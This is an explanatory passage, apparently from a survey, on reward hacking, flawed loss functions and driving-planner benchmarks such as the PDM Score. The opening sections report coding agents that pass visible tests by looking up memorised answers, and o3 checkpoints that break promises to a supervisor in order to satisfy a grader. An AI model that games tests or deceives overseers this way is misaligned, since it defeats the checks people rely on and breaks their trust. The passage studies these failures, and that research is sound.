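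*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared finished coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, which narrowed the gap between the two scores but never closed it. One agent, asked to build a compiler, wrote 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the tests. But a gap can also arise when a weak model attempts the task as intended and can't make the features work together, so the smaller gap partly reflects greater competence. The agents also had not trained on these tests.

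The difference between these results and those of the programming experiment may depend on whether cheating or doing the task properly is harder for the learner. Exploiting a loophole in testing software takes some skill, which the smallest model seems to have lacked. Refusing to answer takes almost none, while interpreting an image correctly is difficult for a small model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested five models on games with built-in loopholes, and most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. More tasks are easy for a stronger model, so it has less to gain from cheating. This explanation is incomplete, because stopping a car on a ramp is easy, yet only the larger networks did it.

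The training algorithm also matters. In a harsher test, Yao and colleagues gave five points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted a point for anything else. As the model grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with an algorithm called DAPO but stayed at 67–68% with another, RLOO.

### Following the grader or the goal

A learner that does well on both rewards may still be a problem. If the grader rewards what the designers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the designers intended. The two models behave differently only when what the grader rewards conflicts with what the designers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts artificially.

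Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, these described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences. Both copies then got a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the task.

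| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader wants completion | Promises broken if the grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion changed little. After it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, the rate dropped to 9%, which shows that the late version could keep its promise. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

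To check whether the late version was simply better at absorbing documents, Højmark and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on harmless questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, using four stages of the same run. They set the grader, users, company leaders and a fictional EU law against one another in pairs. Better absorption would have affected all the pairs, but on average over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training while the conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two, and all the evidence comes from one training run.

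This experiment suggests that the harm from a flawed reward could grow because a model that has learned to follow its grader will also follow the grader's mistakes. It did not hold a flawed reward fixed and measure the harm, as Pan and colleagues did. Training on a reward that can be hacked seems to make a model follow its grader more closely. In one coding-style test, the grader's preference shifted the behaviour of the ordinary gpt-oss-120b model by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training had taught it to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

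### Who decides what the true reward is

All of these findings depend on a true reward or a judge that the researchers chose. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward was lower because Pan and colleagues included a penalty for the political damage of restricting people who see no sign of an outbreak. A health official might still prefer the larger network's policy.

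Two teams chose opposite goals for the diabetes simulation. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment, so they made cost the true reward and health risk the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, which counted as harm. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and used a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. Training on this proxy lowered the true reward from −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands). A policy that spends more on insulin to protect the patient would therefore fail when judged on cost but could succeed when judged on health.

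The difficulty remains when strong models act as judges. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, with the more accurate grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers when using the list of criteria but preferred the answers from before training when working without it. The trained model covered more points, which the criteria mostly rewarded, but was less accurate and less concise.

The planted flaws may also differ from the mistakes that designers make by accident. Researchers choose flaws that they expect to matter and that a learner might find, so the five harmful cases out of nine do not show how often real errors do harm. Loopholes that the experimenters know about are also easier to count than those nobody has noticed. SpecBench used normal-looking software tests and the o3 study used a real training run, so both are closer to ordinary practice. But SpecBench cannot fully separate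 cheating from inability, and Højmark and colleagues had to invent the conflict between the grader and the company's leaders. None of the experiments involved a physical car or robot, where a learner's strength also depends on its sensors and motors.

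## Loss functions that weigh errors wrongly

Those experiments all planted flaws in reward functions. Loss functions can look safer, because most of them compare a prediction with a known correct answer, such as where a pedestrian was standing. But a loss also determines how much each kind of error counts, and engineers often choose one for other reasons. Shen and colleagues observe that popular losses such as squared error owe their popularity to being easy to compute and having well-understood statistical properties. How those properties relate to a goal like safe driving is mostly an open question. A perception network can therefore reach a low loss while the car that relies on it behaves badly, even if every label is right. (Labels can also record the wrong thing, as when healthcare algorithms predict a patient's costs in place of illness.)

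### The average of two good answers

Suppose an obstacle stands in the road. Half of the recorded drivers pass it 2 metres to the left, and half pass it 2 metres to the right. A network has to predict one position x, measured in metres to the right of the obstacle, and the loss is the squared distance from where the driver went. The expected loss is

½(x − 2)² + ½(x + 2)² = x² + 4

The squared-error loss is lowest at x = 0, where the obstacle stands. It is 4 there, compared with 8 at either of the positions that drivers chose. Testing the network on held-out recordings would not expose the problem if the engineers used squared error there too, because a network that steers at the obstacle would get the best possible score.

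Squared error is lowest at the mean. If 70% of drivers went right, the prediction with the lowest squared error would be 0.8 metres to the right, and a car of ordinary width would still hit the obstacle. Absolute distance is lowest at the median, so with a 70–30 split it would give the correct answer of 2 metres to the right. But with an even split, every position between the two paths has the same expected loss, including the position of the obstacle.

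*Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) shows this with real traffic data. When the network could predict only one path for a vehicle at a junction, it predicted roughly the average of going straight and turning right. When it could predict two paths, it predicted one going straight and one turning right.

Robots that learn by imitation can fail in the same way. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on four simple navigation tasks in which the demonstrations took between 2 and 16 different routes. A regression policy, which outputs a single answer, followed the invalid average of the routes and never succeeded on any task. It also never succeeded on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. Another policy learned only one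 of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time, so a robot doesn't need to learn every good answer.

The usual remedy is to have the network output several paths with a probability for each. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) calls such mixtures a de facto standard for predicting how other road users will move. The most common error scores for these predictions count only the path closest to what happened. A network that predicts six paths for a cyclist gets a perfect score if one of them is right, but the car still has to decide which of the six to plan for.

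Averaging may also be a less common cause of failure than the obstacle example suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared regression policies on 28 robot benchmarks with generative policies, which learn a distribution of actions and sample from it. When both kinds used the same network architecture, regression did about as well on most tasks and fell clearly behind on only a few that required high precision. Replacing a generative policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered success only from 97% to 95% when pushing a T-shaped block, and from 80% to 76% when hanging up a tool. If the policy had learned two distinct ways of acting, the average should have done much worse.

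Their explanation is that demonstrations are sparse compared with the number of ways a scene can look. The network rarely sees two conflicting actions in nearly the same situation, so it can learn a single action for each. Datres and colleagues estimated that five standard simulated datasets had averages of 1.0 to 1.2 distinct options over the longer of two planning horizons, compared with 2.3 for the tissue task. Regression's good results on the standard benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a road where drivers choose different actions in the same situation.

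### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Often only one answer is right, but some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose a car's camera picks up a shape that is a pedestrian with probability p. Braking for nothing costs 1 unit, failing to brake for a pedestrian costs 1,000, and correct decisions cost nothing:

expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × 1

expected cost of driving on = p × 1,000

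Braking is cheaper when 1,000p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.001. For any pair of costs, the car should brake when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. That is also the threshold that gives the most correct answers, so a designer who aims for plain accuracy is treating a dead pedestrian and a needless stop as equally bad. The difference is large for a thousand shapes that each have a 2% chance of being a pedestrian:

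| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake above 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 20,000 |
| Brake above 0.001 | 0 | 980 | 2% | 980 |

Passengers wouldn't accept a car that stopped 980 times for no reason, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. If a false alarm is a hundredth as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to about 0.01. Someone has to choose this ratio, as with the weights in a reward function.

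One might reply that the loss doesn't need to include these costs at all. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, charges a network that states probability q an amount −ln q if the pedestrian is there and −ln(1 − q) if not. The expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

If an event has true probability p and the network outputs q, the slope of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to q is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is zero only when q = p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the true probability, and a later planning step can compare that output with a threshold set by the costs. If the costs change, the engineers can change the threshold without retraining the network.

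This reply holds as long as the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in a thousand of the cases where the network outputs 0.001 contain a pedestrian. A small miscalibration near the threshold can lead to a much worse decision. If the true probability is 0.005 and the network outputs 0.0005, the car drives on at an expected cost of 5, when braking would have cost about 1. The error adds only about 0.007 to the cross-entropy. If these cases make up 1% of the data, the average loss rises by 0.00007, which is too little to notice. Checking the calibration directly also takes a lot of data, because 10,000 cases with a true probability of 0.001 contain only about ten pedestrians.

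Calibration can also fail when conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and differed only in the random numbers used in the last stage of training. Their calibration was almost identical for the four types of camera in the training data, but differed for a fifth type absent from that data. A threshold that suited both networks with the original cameras could suit only one network, or neither, with the new camera.

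The reply also holds only if the network has enough capacity to get every probability right. When it doesn't, training improves whatever lowers the average loss most. If 99% of labelled objects are parked cars and 1% are people about to step into the road, cutting the loss by 0.01 on every car lowers the average about twice as much as cutting it by 0.5 on every person. Choosing a better threshold later cannot separate cases that the network never learned to distinguish.

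Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, tested a loss that puts more weight on dangerous errors. A standard measure of a detected box is how much it overlaps with the true one. A box one metre too far away can overlap as much as a box one metre too close, but it makes the car think it has more room than it does. Their loss gives each point of the true box a weight of

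(distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α

For a car whose centre is 10 metres away, with its near side at 8 metres and its far side at 12, the near side counts about five times as much as the far side when α is 4.

They added this loss to SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans a path, and averaged the results over ten training runs:

| Detection loss | Standard detection score | Collision rate | Distance from the human driver's path |
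|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43% | 0.111% | 0.59 m |
| With added weighting, α = 2 | 51.68% | 0.086% | 0.60 m |
| With added weighting, α = 4 | 51.46% | 0.078% | 0.60 m |

An engineer choosing by either the detection score or the distance from the human's path would have picked the version with the most collisions. This was an open-loop test, so the collision rates may not predict crashes on a road. The weighting didn't always involve a trade-off, since the standard scores also improved when Liao and colleagues used it to fine-tune two separate object detectors.

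### Detection scores that ignore the driving situation

Scores for object detectors have the same weakness as unweighted losses. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) points out that the usual scores count a missed parked car far away as heavily as a missed car braking just ahead. Average precision, the best known of these scores, depends on how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are false, but not on where the self-driving car is going.

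Philion and colleagues proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors would change the car's plan. They trained a planner, a network that predicts where a human driver's car will be over the next few seconds, from a map and the true positions of nearby objects. To score a detector, they run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and add up the difference between the two sets of predictions over the future time steps:

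PKL = Σ D_KL(prediction with true objects ‖ prediction with detected objects)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical. Suppose that with the true objects the planner gives a 90% chance of braking and 10% of driving on. If the detector misses the car ahead, these become 10% and 90%, and the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If it misses a parked car and the chances become 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002. (The percentages are invented.)

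The researchers tested the score by deleting five vehicles from each scene. PKL got worse when the deleted vehicles were closer or faster, while the standard score for the dataset hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of faulty detections that the two scores ranked differently, and asked which was more dangerous. Of 730 responses covering 75 scenes, 79% matched PKL's ranking. The respondents were online workers, and some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

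A score of this kind misses errors that don't affect its planner. Philion and colleagues describe a scene in which the detector reported several people who weren't there, but got a good score because the car was waiting at a traffic light. They acknowledge that a robotaxi would need to detect people on the pavement accurately. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that scores can change with the planner, so engineers should compare detectors only when they use the same planner, and should test that planner thoroughly first.

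Some later scores replace the learned planner with hand-written rules. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) distinguishes safe misses from unsafe ones by counting only visible objects that would significantly affect the car's plan. It also compares the corners of boxes rather than their centres, because planning depends on how much clearance the car has. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in detecting objects and lanes, and accounts for how severe a resulting accident would be. It warns, however, that a good score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle.

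Standard scores are still informative. Liao and colleagues report earlier closed-loop simulations in which the strength of the correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for average precision and 0.81 for the dataset's own combined score. Averaging the combined score with a measure of whether detected boxes fully covered the near side of objects raised the strength to 0.93.

### Adding up losses in different units

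A single network in a car often learns several tasks at once, so engineers have to add up losses that measure different things. The units affect how much each loss counts, as they do for the terms of a reward function. For example, switching a depth error from metres to centimetres makes that loss a hundred times larger.

*Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) showed how much the loss weights matter. Its network learned to classify each pixel in a street scene, predict the vector from each pixel to the centre of its object, and estimate depth.

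| How the losses were weighted | Overlap with true classes | Object centre error (pixels) | Depth error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 59.4% | 4.61 | 0.640 |
| Equal weights | 50.1% | 3.79 | 0.592 |
| Best weights from a search | 62.8% | 3.61 | 0.549 |
| Weights learned in training | 63.4% | 3.50 | 0.522 |

With equal weights, the shared network classified pixels much worse than a network trained only for that, while with good weights it beat the separate networks on all three tasks. To avoid a costly search, Kendall and colleagues let the network learn a noise level σ for each task. For two tasks with losses L₁ and L₂, the total is

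L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + ln σ₁ + ln σ₂

A larger σ reduces the weight on a task, and the logarithm stops σ from growing without limit. For a fixed loss L, the total is lowest when σ² = L, so the formula in effect divides each loss by twice its own size. This cancels the units, but the weights don't measure how important each task is. If the distance to pedestrians is hard to estimate, its loss stays large and its weight falls, no matter how much the car depends on that estimate.

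Engineers still use this method. *TRACE* (2026), a system that learns from electrocardiograms, applies it to one loss between 0.02 and 0.05 and another between 4 and 8. At those sizes, the formula would eventually weight the smaller loss 80 to 400 times as heavily as the larger one. *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch* (2026) warns that such large gaps can make training unstable, and proposes limits on the learned weights. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) notes that well-chosen fixed weights can match or beat more complex methods, but are hard to find without an exhaustive search. It looks for weights that show signs of balanced training, such as gradients of similar size from each task.

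These methods can improve accuracy on every task, but they can't determine how much depth accuracy is worth giving up for better classification. Kendall and colleagues found that usually no single weighting was best for all tasks, and asked whether the problem has a solution without a higher-level goal.

### Equal losses, different behaviour

Even a sensible loss may not determine how a model behaves on new kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models can behave very differently on data from other sources, and arbitrary details such as the random starting point determine which one the engineers get.

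Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. If cases are growing by 0.1 a day, β could be 0.2 with D = 10, or 0.6 with D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, so they have the same loss. But in the standard epidemic model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15% with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second.

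D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Models that did slightly better on the ordinary test were not reliably better on the altered images, so an engineer could not have used the ordinary test to choose a robust model.

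*Much Ado About Noising* provides a looser example, since its robot policies differed in how they were trained as well as their random seeds. Regression and generative policies had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, but in one comparison using human demonstrations, the generative policies succeeded 78% of the time and the regression policies 58%. The researchers attribute the gap to what happens after a small mistake puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations don't cover. The generative policies' actions there stayed closer to the kinds of action an expert would take.

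Engineers can't fix the averaging problem by retraining with squared error, because the new network will also steer the car towards the obstacle. They have to change the loss or what the network outputs. When a training process is underspecified, however, some of the models it produces may be fine, and the engineers need a way to tell which. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for the conditions a system will face, such as a new camera or a different group of patients, though these tests can only cover conditions that somebody has thought of.

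## Tests of driving planners without correct answers to compare with

A stress test also needs a way to score the planner, the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses its path and speed. Researchers long measured how far the planner's path was from a human driver's recorded path, but many now use weighted scores such as the PDM Score.

### Distance from the human's path

Displacement error is the average distance between the planned position and the human's recorded position at T moments over the next few seconds:

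error = (1/T) × Σ ‖planned position at t − human's position at t‖

Suppose a human drove past a row of parked cars. One plan follows the same path more slowly and is 3 metres behind the human on average. Another plan matches the human's speed but runs 1 metre further to the right, so it has the lower error even though it scrapes a parked car.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared this error with closed-loop results for seven planners. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, which tests planners on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator and gives a driving score based on route completion and infractions.

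| Planner | Displacement error | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.6 |

The rank correlation would be −1 if planners with lower error always drove better. The study reports −0.36, although the ranks in its table give about −0.14. With only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from chance. The weak agreement between the two measures comes from TCP, which ranked last on both. Without TCP, the correlation is about +0.37, so among the other six, planners closer to the human tended to drive worse.

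A planner can get a low error without using camera images. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, involve trivial straight driving. A network that received only the car's own motion matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes, because the human driver usually continued as before.

Planners with cameras can learn a similar shortcut. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, trained a planner on recordings from a new vehicle and found that it used the car's current acceleration to infer what the driver was doing. If the driver had already started to brake, the planner slowed down because of that reading rather than the camera image. This works on recordings, but no human brakes first when the planner is driving. The researchers exposed the shortcut by changing the acceleration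 input but not the images. They then hid that input in half of the training examples and added noise to it in the rest.

Distance from the human driver's path is still useful as one term among several. In *PerlAD*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner's speed control with a hand-written reward that deducts 50 points for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for hitting a vehicle or crossing a double solid line, and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. They also deducted the distance from the human's path, because rules based on their data could not cover everything a good driver does, such as slowing down for a stop sign. On ten difficult Bench2Drive routes, the planner scored 53.6 with the distance term alone, 65.7 without it, and 74.0 with the full reward.

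### The PDM Score

NAVSIM gives a planner one set of sensor readings and asks for a four-second plan. A simulated controller steers the car along the plan, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark then scores the result:

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC (no collision) | The car causes no collision | 1, or 0.5 if it hits a static object, or 0 if it hits a road user |
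| DAC (drivable area compliance) | The car stays on the road surface | 1 or 0 |
| TTC (time to collision) | The car never gets so close that it would soon hit someone if it kept its speed and direction | 1 or 0 |
| EP (ego progress) | Distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
| C (comfort) | Acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits | 1 or 0 |

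A plan that causes no collision, stays on the road, keeps its distance, makes 80% of the possible progress and drives smoothly scores 1 × 1 × (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. A plan that makes full progress but follows another car too closely scores 7/12, or about 0.58. A plan to stay parked when the car could have moved also scores 0.58, because it loses only the points for progress.

The PDM Score ranks staying parked above crashing, which most of the reward functions in the audit by Knox and colleagues failed to do. A plan that hits another car scores 0, and staying parked scores 7/12, or about 0.58. But the score can still favour very dangerous driving. Seven perfect plans and five crashes also average 7/12, so a planner that maximises the average score should set off unless it expects to crash in at least five of every twelve four-second drives.

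The score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used the formula to choose among its own plans. The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from that planner and from a 2023 competition. The NAVSIM paper calls them reasonable and robust, because equal weights would have left the top three entries in its 2024 competition in the same order. This shows only that the ranking of finished planners is stable, and planners trained with different weights might still drive differently.

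*S2Planner* (2026) points out that the benchmark has to calculate the score for each scene before averaging. If a planner drives one scene perfectly but in another hits a car and leaves the road, its average score is 0.5. Multiplying the averaged columns of a results table would give at most 0.25.

A later version of the benchmark, NAVSIM v2, uses the Extended PDM Score. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives its formula, which also multiplies the score by terms for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. The weighted average adds terms for lane keeping and for comfort across successive plans. As *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains, a planner gets full marks on any term where the human driver also broke the rule. This avoids penalizing a car for crossing a line with good reason, but it also excuses needless crossings. The benchmark then tests the planner again on artificial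 views from near where its first plan ended, and multiplies the two results.

### How well the score predicts closed-loop driving

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the PDM Score and the Bench2Drive driving score across eight planners with results on both benchmarks. This is much higher than the correlation for displacement error. However, the eight planners also differ in their sensors, networks and training data, and repeated Bench2Drive runs of one planner can differ by about five points.

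Among the separate terms, progress had the highest correlation with closed-loop driving, at 0.83. The correlation was 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The low figure for collisions doesn't mean that they matter less. All eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on that term, so it barely distinguished them. One planner, SafeDrive, also lowered the correlation considerably, because it had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for collisions rises to about 0.67, still below the 0.83 for progress.

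The study's suggestion that SafeDrive lost points in Bench2Drive for driving too slowly is doubtful. The version of the test used for this comparison reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than two planners that beat it in Bench2Drive.

A planner can also get a high PDM Score without reacting to traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored information from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. The planner then had information about the road layout and its own speed and acceleration, but not about the other cars or the colour of the traffic lights.

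| Input to DrivoR | PDM Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 |
| Neither | 72.9 |

The planner with memories beat several published planners that used cameras. It drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense, and a slower car meets fewer others in four seconds. At red lights, the car was often already braking when the scene began, and the planner kept braking. Replacing the cameras with memories hurt performance much more in the closed-loop tests Bench2Drive and RealEngine. Competitors could not use memories this way on NAVSIM, because it does not give planners their exact location. Planners with cameras may well react to traffic, but their high NAVSIM scores are not evidence that they do.

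### What planners do when they train on the score

Many planners learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with the PDM Score or a similar measure as the reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the group behind *Beyond the Benchmark*, examined the effects of this training and found three ways in which driving can get worse while the score drops little or not at all.

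The simplest flaw is leaving something out of the score. NAVSIM records whether a car is driving against the traffic, but the PDM Score gives this a weight of zero. Zhu and colleagues took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways, some into the oncoming lane, without changing their speed. They kept 42 matched pairs in which both plans passed the collision and road checks and made nearly the same progress. The wrong-way plans covered 8.8 metres against the traffic on average, but their mean score differed from that of the other plans by only 0.00002. If the PDM Score had used direction as a multiplier, as the Extended PDM Score does, the gap would have been about 0.8.

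Thresholds also hide differences between plans. Plans failed the comfort test in only 0.14% of evaluations, so nearly all of them get the same two comfort points out of a total of twelve. No plan can fail one of the test's six checks, on sideways acceleration, because the value reported for the simulated car is always zero. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, some of one planner's 800 candidate plans tied for the best score. An average of 147 plans tied in these scenes, and their peak sideways acceleration ranged from about 1 to 6 metres per second squared. A passenger would notice the difference, but the score does not favour the gentler plans.

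The third gap is between the planned motion and the executed motion. The score applies to the path the simulated car follows, after the controller has smoothed out much of the jerkiness in the plan. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in the ReCogDrive planner's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared on average, but the peak that the simulated car reached rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues smoothed the positions in another planner's zigzagging plans, which removed at least 70% of the wobble in direction but changed the average score by less than 0.01.

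These gaps allow driving to get worse, and it did in several planners. The table gives each planner's results after imitation and then after reinforcement learning. Heading jitter measures how much the planned direction of travel wobbles.

| Planner | PDM Score | Right direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
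| ReCogDrive, larger version | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

NoRD is the counterexample, because its score rose more than the others' and it also improved on nearly every other measure. It started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from learning strange paths. Zhu and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

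Zhu and colleagues scored the same plans with the broader Extended PDM Score. Both versions of ReCogDrive still scored higher after reinforcement learning than before it, because their gains on other terms outweighed the worse lane keeping. On the full two-stage test, however, the gains of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive were within statistical noise, while NoRD's score rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

Adding the missing direction term to the objective seems to help. The TOAD method searches for the plan with the highest predicted score without changing the planner. When it used the original score, the plans with the highest predictions drove in the wrong direction more often. With a score that included direction, the chosen plans drove in the right direction slightly more often than without the search. The two versions of TOAD also differed in other ways, so the direction term may not fully explain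 the difference.

### The same plans carried out in two ways

All of those scores came from single plans. Zhu and colleagues also let the planners replan every half second for four seconds, in 288 simulated scenes chosen because an earlier planner had failed in them. They ran each scene both with a tracking controller, which makes the car follow the plan approximately, as in NAVSIM, and with playback, which moves the car exactly as planned.

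| Planner | PDM Score with a tracking controller | PDM Score with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Reinforcement learning improved ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive when a controller carried out their plans but made them much worse under playback. After reinforcement learning, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 under playback. (TOAD's figures are without and with the search.)

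Qwen-Drive's plans show how this can happen. In an earlier set of 287 playback runs, 83% of its plans after reinforcement learning called for the car to slow down between half a second and one second ahead. But the car replanned after half a second, and the new plan usually set a higher speed for that same moment. In 196 of the scenes, every new plan set a higher speed. In one scene, the car sped up from 18 to 62 km/h in four seconds and ran off the road at a junction.

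The reversal does not show that these planners would drive worse in a real car, which has a controller between the plan and the wheels. Zhu and colleagues note that a controller that makes a planner work well is not a fault in the benchmark. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), the planner's own technical report, found that reinforcement learning helped in another closed-loop simulator, AlpaSim. The rate at which the car left the road fell from 24% to 12%, and the score rose from 0.27 to 0.37, although the car made less progress. The playback results do show that an improved score can depend on a component that the planner's designers may later replace.

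### Only the first half-second counts

*Beyond the Benchmark* found a reversal without changing how the car carries out its plans. The researchers, from Toyota and the University of North Texas, adapted a published planner to a new vehicle using 51 minutes of ordinary human driving in a city centre. They evaluated its plans with an extended PDM Score that also has terms for stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic.

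The closed-loop tests used 90 four-second events, half of them situations where the published planner's plans had failed. The planner drove in a simulator where a video model generated the front-camera view, and the planner replanned every 0.53 seconds.

| Training | Score of single plans | Closed-loop success | Collisions | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
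| Imitation on the new recordings | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then training on the score of single plans | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then the corrected training | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

The planner trained on the score had a much better score than the published planner, but almost three times as many collisions. Imitation accounts for most of the improvement in the score and some of the extra collisions. Training on the score then raised the score from 0.784 to 0.809, while the success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1%, or by about six events out of 90.

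The researchers trace the failures to the score covering a whole four-second plan when the car carries out only the first 0.53 seconds before it replans. To examine that short stretch, they kept the camera images fixed, varied the car's speed and measured how much the planned speed exceeded the current speed. The difference was 0.18 metres per second for the published planner, 0.64 for the planner after imitation and 0.70 for the planner trained on the score.

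Such an offset barely affects the score, which changed by less than 0.001 on average when the researchers made the first stretch of human drives 1 metre per second faster. But in closed-loop driving, each new plan starts at the speed the car reached under the last one. If seven plans in a row each added 0.7 metres per second, the car would be going nearly 18 km/h faster within four seconds.

This explains why training on the score did not remove the offset. It explains the additional collisions less well, because the planner already had most of the offset after imitation, when it still succeeded in 84.4% of events. The training may also have changed something else. Most of the gain in the score came from the comfort term, and progress fell slightly.

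The correction scores the drive that results from replanning. During training, the program carries out the first part of a plan, updates the car's speed and position, asks for a new plan and repeats this over a recorded sequence. It keeps using the recorded camera images, which stay close to what the car would see during a few seconds. The reward is

reward = score of the resulting drive × (0.5 + 0.5·h)

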